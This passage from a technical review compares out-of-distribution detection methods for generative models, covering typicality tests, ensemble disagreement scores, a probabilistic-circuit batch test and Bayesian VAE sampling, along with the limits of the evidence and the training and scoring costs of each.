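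Their own method uses a single model and did better than the ensemble, reaching 99.1% on the weather data. It trains the model to take an inefficient, crooked path from noise to data when the input is slightly altered, so that such a path indicates an invalid input. This training requires artificial OOD examples, which the ensemble does not need. The method also checks the input to a forecast, whereas the likelihood scores in the VAE studies check an image on its own.

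For batches, the newest comparison goes in another direction. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use *probabilistic circuits*, which build a distribution over many variables by repeatedly mixing and multiplying simpler ones. Every node in the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables. The typicality test uses only the likelihood at the top node. Their test averages the likelihoods at many nodes over the batch and measures how far this list of averages is from the list expected under the model:

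S = ‖average node likelihoods in the batch − expected node likelihoods‖

The circuit gives exact expected values and an approximate threshold, so the test needs no held-out data. On tabular data and MNIST, it did better than typicality, plain likelihood and an uncertainty score, and the nodes with the largest differences indicate which variables have changed. Like typicality, it misses any change that leaves the averages it checks the same. So far it works only for discrete variables, and the exact calculation depends on properties of circuits that flows and VAEs lack.

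None of these newer studies tests the standard deviation, entropy or disagreement score on the likelihoods of a large flow or diffusion ensemble. That test would show directly whether the VAE results hold for newer models.

### How much the comparisons can support

Most of the evidence for the disagreement score comes from VAEs and images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Most of the tests swap one whole dataset for another. The held-out clothing test is closer to detecting a new kind of object in otherwise similar data, and the disagreement score's performance fell to about 69% on it.

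Neither VAE study reports how much its results vary between training runs. With about 5,000 images in each group, randomly selecting the test images adds an error of only about half a percentage point to an AUROC near 60%. Training can have a much larger effect. The typicality results of Bergamin and colleagues' two Glow models differed by 22 points, even though the models had almost equal likelihoods on test data. The gaps between disagreement and typicality are often larger than 22 points, but many of the gaps between individual disagreement scores are not.

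Both studies also apply the typicality test to single images. This is a fair comparison for a system that must judge each input separately, but it provides little evidence about batches, which Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for. Neither study tried the disagreement scores on batches, so their results don't show which approach would do better with 10 or 25 images from the same source.

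### Costs in training and use

Typicality needs one trained model and one likelihood for each new input. A developer also has to estimate the entropy once, but this adds little work. Bomatter and colleagues took about 20 hours to train a flow-matching model on one L40S graphics processor and about six minutes to compute 1,000 likelihoods. At that speed, estimating the entropy would take 4.5 hours with their 45,000 training images or half an hour with their 5,000 held-out images.

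An ensemble multiplies both training time and scoring time. The main comparison between datasets took Bomatter and colleagues around 100 hours of processor time, and the four additional models for WAIC added 400. Scoring one image takes about 0.36 seconds with one model and 1.8 seconds with five, unless the models run in parallel on separate processors. An ensemble of 200 models would need 72 seconds per image, and training them separately would take 4,000 hours.

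Sampling many models from one training process avoids most of the computation needed to train them separately. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato think a Bayesian VAE takes little more computation to train than an ordinary one, because an SGHMC step needs the same kind of gradient calculation as an ordinary step. Glazunov and Zarras measured how long it took to reach the same likelihoods as an ordinary VAE, and found SGHMC much slower than SWAG. Both can be right if SGHMC needs more steps, which Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato mention as a possibility.

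SWAG was the fastest of the three sampling methods to train, but also the least accurate. Its best AUROC on FashionMNIST→MNIST was 82.5%, compared with 99.6% for Bayes by Backprop, the slowest to train. SWAG saves time only in training, since all three methods evaluate 200 decoders for every new image.
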